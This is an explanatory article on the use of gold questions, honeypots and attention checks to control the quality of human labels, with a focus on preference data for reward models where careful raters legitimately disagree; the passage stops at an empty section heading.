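# Gold questions, honeypots and attention checks when correct preference labels are contested

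## What gold questions and attention checks are, and what they assume

Gold questions are test items with a known answer. A researcher hides them among the ordinary items of a labeling job to check whether the workers are careful. The method developed on crowdsourcing platforms such as CrowdFlower, in tasks with one right answer, where a mismatch is plainly a mistake. AI developers also need quality control when they pay people to judge which of two chatbot answers is more helpful or less harmful. Careful people often disagree about such judgments, so a mismatch with the stored answer may be either a mistake or an honest difference of opinion.

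### How preference labels train a reward model

A rater is a person paid to label items. Research papers also use the terms annotator, labeler, worker and crowdworker. In a preference task, the rater reads a prompt and two or more responses to it, usually written by a language model, and gives a preference label by picking the best response.

Developers collect these labels because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual alternative. Developers first use human feedback to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This split lets them test the reward model separately. It also means that the raters' habits, good and bad, affect the chatbot's answers to prompts that no rater saw.

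The standard reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. Each response has a score. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2.2 gives 0.9. In training, the developer adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The best-fitting lead is about 2.2 if 90 of 100 raters chose A, and about 0.4 if 60 did.

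The formula treats every choice as a noisy reading of one underlying strength, so its output doesn't show where the noise came from. A 60–40 split could come from 100 attentive raters who hold different views, or from a panel in which four raters in five click at random and the rest read the responses and all prefer A. The reward model ends up with the same lead of 0.4 in both cases. A developer would want to remove the random clicks but might well want to keep the difference of views, so it matters what a quality check detects.

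An item is clear-cut if nearly all careful raters give the same answer, and contested if careful raters who understood the instructions give different answers. Preference data contain many pairs that look contested. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that raters' preferences diverged on about 39 percent of the pairs in *MultiPref*, a set of about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four raters. Some of those disagreements must be mistakes, so the figure doesn't directly count contested items.

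### The kinds of check

A gold question is an item whose answer the researcher fixed in advance, and it appears unannounced among the ordinary items. The fixed answers form the answer key, and the gold ratio is the share of a job's items that are gold questions. A simple gold question for a preference task might pair the prompt "How many days are there in a leap year?" with one response that gives 366 and another that discusses the weather. A rater who prefers the second response almost certainly did not read the item.

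Better-designed gold questions can detect more kinds of rater problems. If the instructions rank accuracy above style, the researcher can pair a plain, correct answer with a polished one that contains a false date. Raters who choose the polished one may have missed the rule. A comparison of two short programs, only one of which runs correctly, can expose a lack of skill. The researcher has to use the item's design to infer which problem a rater has, because any of them could lead to a wrong answer.

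Some annotation tools call a hidden gold question a honeypot. *Automated QA, Review & Honeypots*, a page in the documentation for the image-labeling tool CVAT, describes honeypots as images with trusted annotations that the software mixes at random into regular jobs. Kili Technology's *Honeypot overview* uses the word in the same sense. Kili's software compares a rater's label with a trusted reference label and computes a "Honeypot score" from the match.

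An attention check tests only whether the rater is reading, often by telling them which answer to pick. In a preference task, one of the responses might end with the sentence "To show that you are reading, choose response B." *Quality Control Features*, the documentation for another annotation tool, Potato, treats attention checks and gold items as separate functions. Its sample attention check tells the rater to select "Positive." In the sample settings, the software also fails any answer given in under three seconds, warns the rater after two failures and blocks them after five. A rater who has poor judgment, lacks the relevant skill or misunderstands the task can still pass every check.

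Applicants take a screening test before the paid work, and their results decide who is admitted. An applicant might read the guidelines, compare 20 pairs of responses and need to match the answer key on at least 16. The test can reveal misunderstanding and lack of skill before the developer pays for any labels. It reveals little about how attentive applicants will be later in the job, because they know they are being tested and have good reason to concentrate.

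Gold questions and most screening tests assume that a careful, competent rater would give the keyed answer, an assumption that attention checks largely avoid. It can be doubtful even for simple examples. Potato's sample gold file includes the review "The food was okay but nothing special," with "neutral" as the key, but many attentive readers would see mild disappointment in it and mark it negative.

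### Ten gold questions and a pass mark of seven

Suppose a job contains ten gold questions, each with two possible answers, and a rater must match the key on at least seven. These numbers are realistic, since Potato's sample configuration also requires 70 percent accuracy after ten gold questions. It inserts one gold question every 20 items, so a rater would label about 200 items before first being evaluated.

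A rater who flips a coin on ten questions can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences of answers. Of these, 120 match the key on exactly seven questions, 45 on eight, 10 on nine and 1 on all ten. That makes 176 passing sequences, or 17 percent. The rest of the table uses the same binomial calculation with other chances of a match. In the last column, the pass mark is still 70 percent, but the test has 50 questions.

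| Rater | Chance of matching the key on one item | Passes with 7 of 10 | Passes with 35 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 0.5 | 17% | 0.3% |
| Careful, clear-cut items | 0.9 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Careful, contested items | 0.6 | 38% | 10% |

The short test works reasonably well when the gold questions are clear-cut items. In a pool of 90 careful raters and 10 coin-flippers, it turns away about eight coin-flippers and one careful rater. If the gold questions are contested items, it still turns away about eight coin-flippers, but also 56 careful raters.

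Lengthening the test makes this worse. With 50 contested gold questions, almost all coin-flippers fail, but so do nine in ten careful raters, because a longer test more precisely measures agreement with the key, which is the wrong thing to measure. Lowering the pass mark doesn't solve the problem either. A pass mark of five out of ten on contested items lets through 83 percent of careful raters, along with 62 percent of coin-flippers.

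The calculation with 0.6 also assumes that each careful rater has a separate 60 percent chance of matching the key on every contested item. Suppose instead that all ten items depend on one question, such as how cautious a chatbot should be, and that 60 percent of raters share the key-writer's view of it. Those raters match the key on nearly every item and pass, while the other 40 percent match it on almost none and fail. The developer is left with attentive raters who agree with the key-writer about caution, and their high agreement with each other will look like proof of quality.

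Using gold questions well therefore depends mostly on choosing the right items, but the sensible advice to make them representative conflicts with the equally sensible advice to keep them clear-cut. CVAT recommends drawing the validation images at random from the full dataset, typically 5 to 15 percent of it, so that they represent the whole. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a similar warning from interviews with ten researchers experienced in labeling projects that gold labels will systematically miss problems if they do not represent the underlying concept. But ten pairs drawn at random from *MultiPref* would include about four on which raters diverged. Restricting the answer key to clear-cut items protects careful raters but leaves the difficult part of their job unchecked.

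Letting raters build the answer key does not remove the problem. Potato can automatically make an item a gold question when, for example, the first three raters to label it all agree. If careful raters split 60–40 on an item with two options, three independent raters will agree by chance 28 percent of the time. In nearly a quarter of those cases they will agree on the minority answer, and the software would then mark most later raters wrong.

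### Three reasons for departing from the key

A gold question might show a user asking how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Response A gives the threshold and a poison helpline number, while Response B declines to answer. The rater has to choose the less harmful response. The answer key lists B, but the rater picks A.

The same recorded label could have any of three causes. The rater may have clicked without reading. The rater may have taken "less harmful" to cover what happens to the user afterwards, when the developer meant only the content of the text. Or the rater may have understood the instructions as the developer did but hold different values, and think it more harmful to refuse a person who may need the information.

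Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, similarly divide disagreement over safety labels into three kinds, each with its own remedy. Operational failures, where raters misunderstand the task or carry it out incorrectly, call for training and quality control. Ambiguous policies call for clearer wording, and differences in values call for deliberation about whose views the data should carry. Under their scheme, "a different reading" covers two situations. Raters who label the whole conversation when told to label only the chatbot's response have failed to follow a clear instruction. But if a policy bans "offensive language" without saying whether quoting it in a lesson counts, the policy is at fault.

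Oesterling and colleagues concede that the line between wording and values is often blurred. One of their examples is a rule that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood." Making that rule precise requires deciding whose understanding of freedom and equality prevails.

Harvey and colleagues identify two more problems that a gold score can conceal. Sometimes the item lacks the information needed to answer it, which retraining can't fix. Sometimes the label comes from the wrong kind of rater. An AI system may match the key perfectly, but its labels are useless to a developer who wanted to know what people prefer.

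Carelessness is harder to recognize than the example of the coin-flipper suggests. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed tended to describe errors as good-faith mistakes, caused by fatigue or by shortcuts such as judging a text by its keywords. Inconsistency is also too common to identify a few bad workers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave on pairs of similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the median rater gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of these pairs.

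Mistaking one cause of disagreement for another harms raters. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers often treated all low-agreement labels as errors and rejected large numbers of raters, who then went unpaid. If the instructions were ambiguous, replacement raters will disagree as well.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Whether a difference in values counts as an error depends on what the developer wants the data for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they agree with it. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs labels of this kind. In descriptive annotation, the researcher wants the raters' own views, as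 in a survey, and disagreement is part of the result.

Röttger and colleagues illustrated the difference by randomly assigning 60 raters to three groups of 20 and having each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to answer whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition. On average, two raters gave the same label to 73.9 percent of posts in the descriptive group, 93.7 percent in the prescriptive group and 72.5 percent in the control group.

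The control group's result matters to anyone who writes gold questions, because it shows that raters needed the detailed guidelines to agree, and that telling them criteria existed was not enough. Suppose a researcher took one member's answers in each group as the key, drew ten posts at random as gold questions and set the pass mark at seven. If the posts are treated as independent, a typical colleague in the prescriptive group would pass more than 99 percent of the time. In the descriptive group, about one attempt in four would fail, even though those raters had done what the researcher asked and reported how they felt. High agreement does not make the guidelines right, and a yes-or-no question about hate speech is simpler than a comparison of two long chatbot responses.

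Under prescriptive annotation, a gold question tests whether the rater can apply the guidelines, and it is fair only to the extent that the guidelines determine the answer. A rater who misses one may need training, but if many raters miss the same one, the researcher should suspect a problem with the guidelines or the answer key. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines inevitably have gaps, which raters fill with personal judgment, so even a strict prescriptive project has items that should not be used as gold questions.

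Descriptive annotation is meant to collect raters' own opinions, so a gold question on a matter of opinion counts some of those opinions as errors. Researchers can still use attention checks, and items so clear-cut that almost all attentive people would give the same answer. Such items do exist in subjective tasks. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that raters agree more at the extremes of a hatefulness scale. A rater who misses several of these items is probably not reading, though it is always possible that they hold an unusual view.

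Preference tasks often fall between the two. A developer may ask for the "more helpful" response, give a paragraph of explanation and leave the rest to the rater. Those instructions don't settle close comparisons, but the developer hasn't asked for a survey of opinion either. A gold question on a close comparison then grades raters on whether they share the key-writer's own preference, which the instructions never told them to follow.

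### How often papers report any check

Published research only partly shows how common these checks are. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 human labeling tasks from 1,603 papers published at the main language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported some quality control or filtering of labels for about a quarter of the tasks, a category that includes attention checks, gold questions, repeated questions and the removal of poor raters. The share was 28.1 percent in 2018–2021 and 23.9 percent in 2022–2025.

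The rate was much higher where crowdworkers did the labeling: 72 percent in work on subjective and social topics and 62.5 percent in other work. Crowdsourcing's share of all tasks fell from 46.7 to 25.0 percent between the two periods, which may explain much of the decline. All these figures are approximate, since two people who read the same papers for this category agreed on only 66 percent of tasks, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that a check missing from a paper may still have taken place. Papers reported handling disagreements between raters by majority vote for 336 of the 2,667 tasks, and by keeping a distribution of labels for 14.

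## How CrowdFlower built gold questions for factual tasks

CrowdFlower, founded in San Francisco in 2007, divided large labeling jobs into small tasks and sent them to raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid work, and other channels. Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues at CrowdFlower described the company's method in *Programmatic Gold* (2011). The jobs were mostly factual, such as checking whether a web address belonged to a particular restaurant. CrowdFlower later became Figure Eight, which Appen agreed to buy (Appen, 2019). Appen's current documentation still recommends much of the same procedure under the name "test questions."

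### Four requirements and their cost

Oleson and colleagues wanted gold questions with irrefutable answers, so that a rater who answered differently was certainly wrong. They wanted each possible answer to occur about equally often. The gold questions also had to look like ordinary items, because raters who can spot them may be careful only on those questions. A rater should rarely see the same gold question twice, because accuracy on the real work falls once raters have learned the gold questions.

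Together these requirements call for a large set. CrowdFlower estimated the size as

gold questions needed = X × P / (N − G),

where X is the number of items in the job, P the largest share that one rater may complete, N the number of items on a page and G the number of gold questions among them. In the company's example, a job has 1,000 items, no rater may label more than 33 percent of them, and each page holds ten items, one of them gold. A rater who reaches the limit labels 330 ordinary items, nine to a page, and so sees about 37 pages. With 37 gold questions, every page can have a fresh one. (If a page holds several gold questions, the result has to be multiplied by G.) With the same settings, a job of 22,000 items needs about 807.

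Balancing the answers to gold questions takes extra work. If only 14.5 percent of the items have the answer "yes," someone has to read about 345 of them to find 50, then discard any whose answer isn't irrefutable. Balance also makes the gold questions less like the ordinary items. In a job where "yes" is rare, workers may suspect that an obvious "yes" is a test.

Making fewer gold questions can save money, but then raters either see repeats or can each do less work. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 per job and says raters see each one only once, so a larger set lets the job finish sooner.

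### Scoring, feedback and the right to contest

New raters at CrowdFlower stayed in a training phase until they had answered four gold questions correctly. The company computed a rater's accuracy once it had four answers to score, and removed raters whose accuracy fell below about 70 percent.

A score based on four answers is rough. One miss leaves a rater at 75 percent, and two leave them at 50. A careful rater with a 90 percent chance of matching the key on each question has about a 5 percent chance of missing two or more. If the questions are contested and the chance of a match is 60 percent, about 52 percent of careful raters would miss two or more and fail the first time they are scored.

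CrowdFlower also used gold questions to train raters, who saw the correct answer and an explanation after each miss. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, expected many raters to skip the instructions and look at them only after being told of a mistake, so raters learned some of the rules from the explanations instead. This is useful when the task has right answers. In a preference task, the same feedback would teach raters the preferences of whoever wrote the answer key, which they would probably apply to the ordinary items too.

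Raters could contest a gold question if they thought its key was wrong, and CrowdFlower disabled the question when too many of them did. Appen has kept this arrangement. Its *How to: Monitoring Test Questions* shows two cases in which every rater contradicted the key. In one, they correctly labeled a tweet negative when the key was "neutral." In the other, they reported 11 likes for a tweet whose count had probably grown since someone wrote the key. According to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, the customer can correct or disable such a question. The software then updates the scores, and raters who failed because of the question can return to work.

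### How the mix of gold answers changes the labels

Le and colleagues, most of whom worked at CrowdFlower, tested whether balance matters. They asked 255 raters to label results from an online retailer's product search as matching, not matching, off topic or spam. For the query "iphone," an iPhone was a match but an iPhone case was not. In the test set, 82.7 percent of results were "not matching."

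The researchers randomly split the raters into five groups with the same instructions and pay but different gold questions. Each rater had to complete 20 gold questions before starting, then saw five more for every 20 ordinary results. For each group, the table shows the share of gold questions with the answer "not matching" and the raters' average performance.

| Gold answers that were "not matching" | Rater accuracy | "Not matching" results that raters labeled correctly | "Not matching" labels that were correct |
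|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 90.9% |
| 23.3% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 89.5% |
| 47.3% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 91.7% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 91.5% |

The more often "not matching" was the right answer to a gold question, the more of the "not matching" results raters identified. Their accuracy also rose, but that is a poor reason to give gold questions the same skew as the job. Someone who always chose "not matching" without reading anything would have been right on 82.7 percent of the test set, which is better than the average rater in every group. That person would also match 84 percent of the gold in the last group and clear a 70 percent pass mark, but would fail in the group where "not matching" was the right answer to only 47.3 percent of the gold.

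When Le and colleagues also combined the labels of five raters by majority vote, accuracy was highest, at 87.7 percent, in the group whose gold was closest to balanced, compared with 85 percent in the group whose gold resembled the job. The gain is small, and they tried each mix only once, with 17 to 37 raters who passed the training. The share of "off topic" answers in the gold also varied. The better argument for balanced gold is that it catches raters who always give the same answer.

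The balance and order of the ordinary items can also affect raters' judgments. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016) had groups of 20 raters on CrowdFlower each judge 30 documents without any gold questions. When 90 percent of the documents were irrelevant and the few relevant ones came last, raters wrongly marked many irrelevant documents as relevant. When half were relevant, order made no detectable difference. The results are preliminary because the experiment covered only one search topic. Qarout and colleagues suggest adding artificial items with known answers to a skewed job, both to restore the balance and to serve as honeypots.

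Gold questions in a preference task can be unbalanced even when A and B are correct equally often. If the response marked correct is nearly always the one that refuses the user's request, or nearly always the longer one, raters may learn that pattern and use it on the ordinary pairs.

### Programmatic gold

To reduce the cost of building a large set of gold questions, CrowdFlower used programmatic gold, in which a program makes the questions by altering items with known answers.

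Suppose raters must check whether a web address belongs to the business in a listing. The listing for Gramercy Tavern, a restaurant in New York, has a link known to be right, for instance because earlier raters all agreed on it. CrowdFlower's staff review past mistakes and find that raters often overlook the city, accepting the website of a Bob's Restaurant in Portland for a listing in Seattle. The staff therefore write a program that changes Gramercy Tavern's location to Albany and gives it another business's phone number, but leaves the name and link unchanged. The link still leads to the New York restaurant, so the correct answer is now "no."

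Because the program introduced the error, it could also generate feedback explaining it. A rater who answered "yes" saw a message saying that the site was for the Gramercy Tavern in New York, that the question was about one in Albany, and that they should check the city. Another program rearranged parts of business names, turning "Nulook Party" into "Automated Party," to catch raters who accepted a roughly similar name. Each alteration had to break the task's rules but leave the listing looking ordinary.

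This made the requirements much easier to meet. Staff could turn a few known items into many gold questions, including ones with rare answers, and choose how often each kind of mistake appeared. The key can still be wrong. If a chain really has a branch in the substituted city, the program has created a true listing and marked it false, which is one reason to let raters contest the key.

*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether language models favor their own answers when they act as judges, used a similar technique on chatbot responses. Its attention checks were prompt–response pairs deliberately made to deserve low ratings on a particular dimension. The researchers removed raters who repeatedly failed and had others redo their work. Average accuracy on the checks in the final dataset was over 97 percent, though removing those raters would itself have raised that figure. Such checks can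 show whether a rater notices a planted defect, but not how well the rater compares two good responses.

### Two experiments with business listings

Oleson and colleagues first tested programmatic (automatically generated) gold on 9,659 business listings. Raters compared the name in each listing with the name on the business's website and corrected the listing if they differed. CrowdFlower ran the job without gold, with handmade gold and with programmatic gold, then audited 100 results from each run. Accuracy was 88 percent without gold and 99 percent with either kind of gold.

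The improvement over no gold is unlikely to be due to chance. The tie between the two kinds of gold is less certain, because one error in 100 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5 percent. The experiment also didn't test the alterations, because the program reused items on which earlier raters had agreed as gold questions without changing them.

The second job used 22,000 listings from a set of 500,000, and raters had to decide whether a web address was the right one. Programmatic gold cut the number of handmade gold questions from 511 to 10, with no sign of a loss in accuracy. Accuracy was 92 percent, against a baseline that the paper gives as 83 percent in its table and 85 percent in its text. If the audits again covered 100 results each, this gap of seven to nine points could be partly chance.

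### Why the method favors easy preference items

Oleson and colleagues state that their method cannot be applied to highly subjective tasks. Programmatic gold needs items on which raters already agree, and alterations that definitely make an answer wrong, such as inserting a false date into a chatbot's response. If a program altered a response to make it "slightly too cautious," raters could still dispute whether it was.

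Clear rules can extend gold questions to some tasks that aren't purely factual, as in prescriptive annotation. Whether an iPhone case matches a search for "iphone" is partly a matter of convention, but CrowdFlower's instructions settled it. Gold questions are harder to use for comparisons that the instructions leave open.

Suppose a developer ignores the warning and writes 100 gold questions for a preference task, 60 clear-cut and 40 contested. Among careful raters, 10 percent give an answer that differs from the key on each clear-cut question, and 40 percent do on each contested one. If half of those raters dispute the question, 5 percent of all careful raters dispute each clear-cut question and 20 percent dispute each contested one. A rule that disables any question disputed by more than 10 percent of raters then removes all 40 contested questions and keeps all 60 clear-cut ones.

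Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent application filed in 2012, would do this sorting automatically. It describes a design and reports no experiments. The system first looks for items on which several raters have given the same answer, and in one version it accepts only unanimous ones. It then estimates how likely the shared answer is to be correct. If three raters have past accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃, the estimate is

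confidence = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃).

When three raters with accuracies of 0.9 agree, the formula gives a confidence of 0.999. But the formula overstates confidence. If three people answer a yes-or-no question by flipping coins and all agree, it gives 0.875, even though their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. As with Potato's automatic gold questions, three careful raters who share a minority view could also set the answer key, here with very high confidence.

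The system has a second filter for items that are already in use. For a question with two possible answers, it computes

subjectiveness = 2 × min(p, 1 − p),

where p is the share of raters who gave the first answer. The value is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.2 for a 90–10 split, 0.8 for a 60–40 split and 1 for an even one. The system removes a gold question when the value exceeds a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would remove every item on which more than a quarter of raters dissent.

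The subjectiveness measure detects disagreement among raters, not errors in the answer key. In Appen's tweet example, everyone chose "negative," so the subjectiveness would be 0 and the question would stay even though its key is wrong. Letting raters contest the key catches that kind of error. But on a close preference comparison, both mechanisms make removal more likely, even if the item is well written and the developer needs to know about the disagreement.

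A rule that accepted only unanimous items as gold could exclude a large part of a preference dataset. *Diverging Preferences* found diverging preferences on 39 percent of the pairs in *MultiPref* and 24 percent of those in *HelpSteer2*, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. The rule would exclude at least those shares, since the study had already set aside pairs on which raters had only slight preferences. The remaining gold questions could still expose people who click at random, but a rater who scores 95 percent on them isn't necessarily 95 percent accurate on the whole job.

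A less drastic remedy is to accept more than one answer. Appen suggests this for sentiment labels, where one careful person may call a tweet "slightly positive" and another "highly positive." *Play Favorites* had experts label part of the data three times and counted any rating between their lowest and highest as accurate. This works on a scale, where a rating can still fall outside the range, but not when the only options are A and B, because accepting both would make every answer correct.

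### Attaching a checkable question to a subjective one

A researcher can also check something else about the same item instead of scoring the opinion. Kittur, Chi and Suh tried this in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (2008), three years before CrowdFlower's paper. They paid people five cents to rate the quality of a Wikipedia article on a seven-point scale and compared the ratings of 14 articles with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators.

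In the first experiment, raters also had to suggest improvements to the article. Of 210 comments, 48.6 percent were useless, such as "None" or the same sentence pasted under every article. Nearly a third of the ratings took less than a minute. Eight raters produced 73 percent of the responses that the researchers flagged as suspect.

In the second experiment, raters had to count the article's references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords summarizing its contents before they rated it. The researchers intended these tasks to make a believable fake answer as much work as an honest one. Useless comments fell to 2.5 percent of 277 responses, ratings made in under a minute fell from 30.5 to 6.5 percent, and the median time rose from 1 minute 30 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds.

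The correlation with the administrators' ratings rose from 0.50 to 0.66. With only 14 articles, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that people did the work than that their judgment improved. Kittur and colleagues also replaced ratings on several criteria with a single overall rating.

In a preference task, a developer could ask which of two responses recommends seeing a doctor, or what date response B gives for a treaty, and then ask which response is better. Only the first question needs an answer key. A rater who holds an unusual view can still pass, while one who hasn't opened the responses will probably fail. But passing doesn't show that the rater weighed the responses honestly or had the knowledge to do so, since someone could find the date and then choose at random. Language models can now supply counts, dates and keywords in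 seconds, so faking a believable answer takes less work than it did in 2008.

The checkable question may also influence the opinion that follows. Kittur and colleagues chose questions that resembled what administrators consider when judging an article, and think this partly explains why the ratings came closer to the administrators'. A rater who has just counted the references is likely to give them more weight. That helps if the developer wants everyone to apply the same criteria. But to learn what raters themselves care about, the developer needs questions that require reading both responses without hinting at what makes one better.

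## How workers come to recognize gold questions

In *Programmatic Gold*, Oleson and colleagues reported that accuracy at CrowdFlower fell from 97 to 85 percent over four jobs as a group of raters got to know the gold questions. Boredom or harder items may explain part of the decline, but once the raters could tell which answers affected their score, they also had a clear incentive to take care over those and hurry through the rest.

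### Why gold questions stand out

A rater may remember a gold question from an earlier page, which is why CrowdFlower tried to avoid repeats. That precaution fails if raters tell each other which questions they have seen. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) showed that a group of raters can identify gold questions by repetition alone, even when the questions look identical to ordinary items. Their 2020 paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, extended this work.

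Gold questions are expensive, so researchers write a small set and show it to many raters, and this repetition can reveal which questions are gold. Suppose a job has 2,000 ordinary items, each labeled by three raters, and 100 gold questions. Every new rater answers ten gold questions as an entry test, then works through pages of nine ordinary items and one gold question. If 100 raters share the work equally, the average gold question will have appeared about 17 times by the end of the job, and each ordinary item only three times. Raters who pool their counts can see which items keep coming up, but a rater working alone would not notice, because no rater needs to see the same item twice.

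Checco and colleagues tested the idea by replaying the logs of two real CrowdFlower jobs, in which raters had assigned sentences from political texts to policy areas. The larger log held 76,183 labels from 230 raters, with a gold ratio of 4.3 percent. The simulated raters worked only on items that the pooled counts marked as probable gold, and answered unmarked gold questions at random. Once the counts were reliable, these raters could skip about half the items. Their accuracy fell by about 4 percent and stayed above the 70 percent pass mark. In some versions of the smaller job, they had to work on only two items in ten.

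The simulation measured accuracy on the gold questions, so the small loss is weak evidence of how much the ordinary labels were damaged. Suppose preference raters behaved the same way on pages of ten pairs, one of them gold, judging the gold pair and four others and flipping a coin for the remaining five. If 90 percent of careful raters would choose response A on an ordinary pair, only about 68 percent of these raters would. The gap between the two responses' reward scores that best fits these choices would shrink from 2.2 to about 0.7, while the raters' gold scores would hardly change.

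This assumes that every rater takes part. Checco and colleagues calculated that if only one in ten did, the pooled counts would grow so slowly that the participants would save almost no time. The researchers also programmed the simulated raters to skip work whenever they safely could.

### What real raters did with marked gold questions

Checco and colleagues ran an experiment with 244 raters from 46 countries. The raters read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and decided whether each review mentioned a problem with size, fit, or neither. Each page had five questions, one of them gold. A control group worked as usual, while a second group saw a colored box around every gold question. A third group saw unreliable marking, with a high-confidence mark on one third of the gold questions, a low-confidence mark on another third, and no mark on the rest.

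Reliable marking raised average accuracy per page from 79.4 to 87.3 percent, with no detectable change in time per page. Raters spent longer on the marked questions but didn't neglect the others. After the first three pages, which gave them a chance to test the marks, they got 92.3 percent of the ordinary questions right, compared with 63.6 percent in the control group. Unreliable marking made no detectable difference to accuracy or time.

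Checco and colleagues suggest that raters did better because they no longer had to worry about hidden tests. That is possible, but the control group may also have been unusually weak. In a pilot without marks, raters averaged 89.7 percent on the same ordinary questions. The job was short, and the raters knew that the marks came from the person who set the task. Raters who secretly found out which questions were gold in a job lasting weeks might be more tempted to skip the rest.

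### When gold questions need to be secret

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues at Amazon tested a more limited form of openness. Raters drew a box around every face in a photograph. A "visible gold" question looked like any other until the rater submitted an answer. The software then displayed the correct boxes next to the rater's own and pointed out any missed faces. CrowdFlower had similarly explained the correct answer after a rater got a gold question wrong.

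The researchers scored raters from 0 to 100 on how closely their boxes overlapped with the correct ones. The average was 73.7 without gold questions and 75.5 when one task in five was visible gold. The average reached 79.3 in an improved version that adjusted how often gold appeared, showed a running score, paid bonuses for good work and blocked raters who kept failing. Other common remedies did worse than no intervention. For example, paying a small flat fee plus a bonus for each correctly marked face reduced the average to 59.5.

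The study supports testing with feedback, but it doesn't show that visible gold questions work better than hidden ones, because the comparison group had no gold questions. It also suggests that testing needs to continue. When all the gold questions came at the start, quality declined as raters completed more tasks, but regular tests kept it steady.

Whether secrecy is necessary depends on what the researcher wants to learn. A question that raters know is a test can still teach them a rule or reveal that they have misunderstood it, and it shows what they can do when they try, as a screening test does. But to measure how carefully raters treat ordinary items, the researcher has to keep them from recognizing the test until they have answered. Telling raters that the job contains gold questions doesn't harm this measurement, and neither does revealing the answer afterwards, as long as the researcher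 doesn't reuse the question with those raters or anyone they talk to.

A developer collecting preference labels could keep two sets of gold questions. Raters could discuss the first openly to learn, for instance, that accuracy matters more than style. The second would stay hidden and measure how carefully they work. Discussing the first set also lets raters object to its answers. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that people can report a faulty answer key only if they see it. This matters even more when the key records somebody's judgment about harm or helpfulness.

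### Countermeasures and what they cost

The most direct countermeasure is to write more gold questions. Checco and colleagues estimated that raising the gold ratio from 4.4 to 12.4 percent would add 54 percent to the cost of a job, assuming that raters earned the minimum wage and that the experts who wrote the gold cost more than four times as much. Even then, the simulated raters took longer to recognize the gold but still stayed above the pass mark. In the job with 2,000 ordinary items, doubling the gold set to 200 would cut the average number of times each gold question appeared from 17 to about eight, still well above three.

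Collecting more labels for each ordinary item would narrow the gap between how often gold questions and ordinary items appear, but every extra label costs money, and Checco and colleagues found that the effect was limited. They also tried always choosing the gold question that raters had seen least often. This made no significant difference, presumably because it spreads appearances more evenly across the gold questions without reducing the total.

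Keeping the same raters for longer is more promising, because fewer newcomers means fewer entry tests. If 20 raters did the example job instead of 100, the average gold question would appear about nine times instead of 17. Checco and colleagues add that experienced raters tend to do better work. For preference labels, unlike factual tasks, a smaller pool has a drawback, because 20 people represent a narrower range of views than 100.

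Programmatic gold could supply a new question each time, but the variations have to differ substantially because software that compares items can detect near copies. Designing them takes skilled work, and the method doesn't suit close preference comparisons.

Researchers can also look for raters who behave differently on gold and ordinary items. Someone who spends a minute on each gold question and five seconds on everything else has probably recognized the gold. But Checco and colleagues warn that time limits can catch honest people who work fast, or who slow down when they notice a test. The comparison is harder to interpret in preference tasks, because even careful raters spend less time on clear-cut gold pairs than on close ordinary ones. They also agree with one another less often on the ordinary pairs, which is the same pattern that random answers to those pairs would produce.

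### Careful raters who fail the checks

Even simple attention checks exclude some people who are doing good work. For *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 raters on CrowdFlower to answer a 34-question survey, mostly about themselves and tasks they had recently completed. The survey contained two easy attention checks, and 432 people failed at least one. The researchers set aside 335 raters whose answers were perfect, and five experts read the responses of the other 665.

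The experts judged that about 40 of those 665 people, just over 6 percent, had followed the instructions and given valid answers but still failed a check. Gadiraju and colleagues call them "gold standard preys." They made up about one in ten of everyone who failed. Among the groups of people who failed, they spent the longest on the survey and gave the fewest unacceptable answers.

The experts classified at least 47 of the people who passed as "smart deceivers," who gave worthless answers in a form that avoided detection, such as "one, two, three" when asked for keywords. A researcher who relied on the two checks alone would have discarded about 40 careful raters and kept at least as many deceivers. The experts had to infer intentions from the answers, so some of these people may have been confused rather than dishonest.

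These checks had obvious answers. A developer who makes gold harder to recognize by choosing closer comparisons will remove more careful raters.

### Why preference tasks are more exposed

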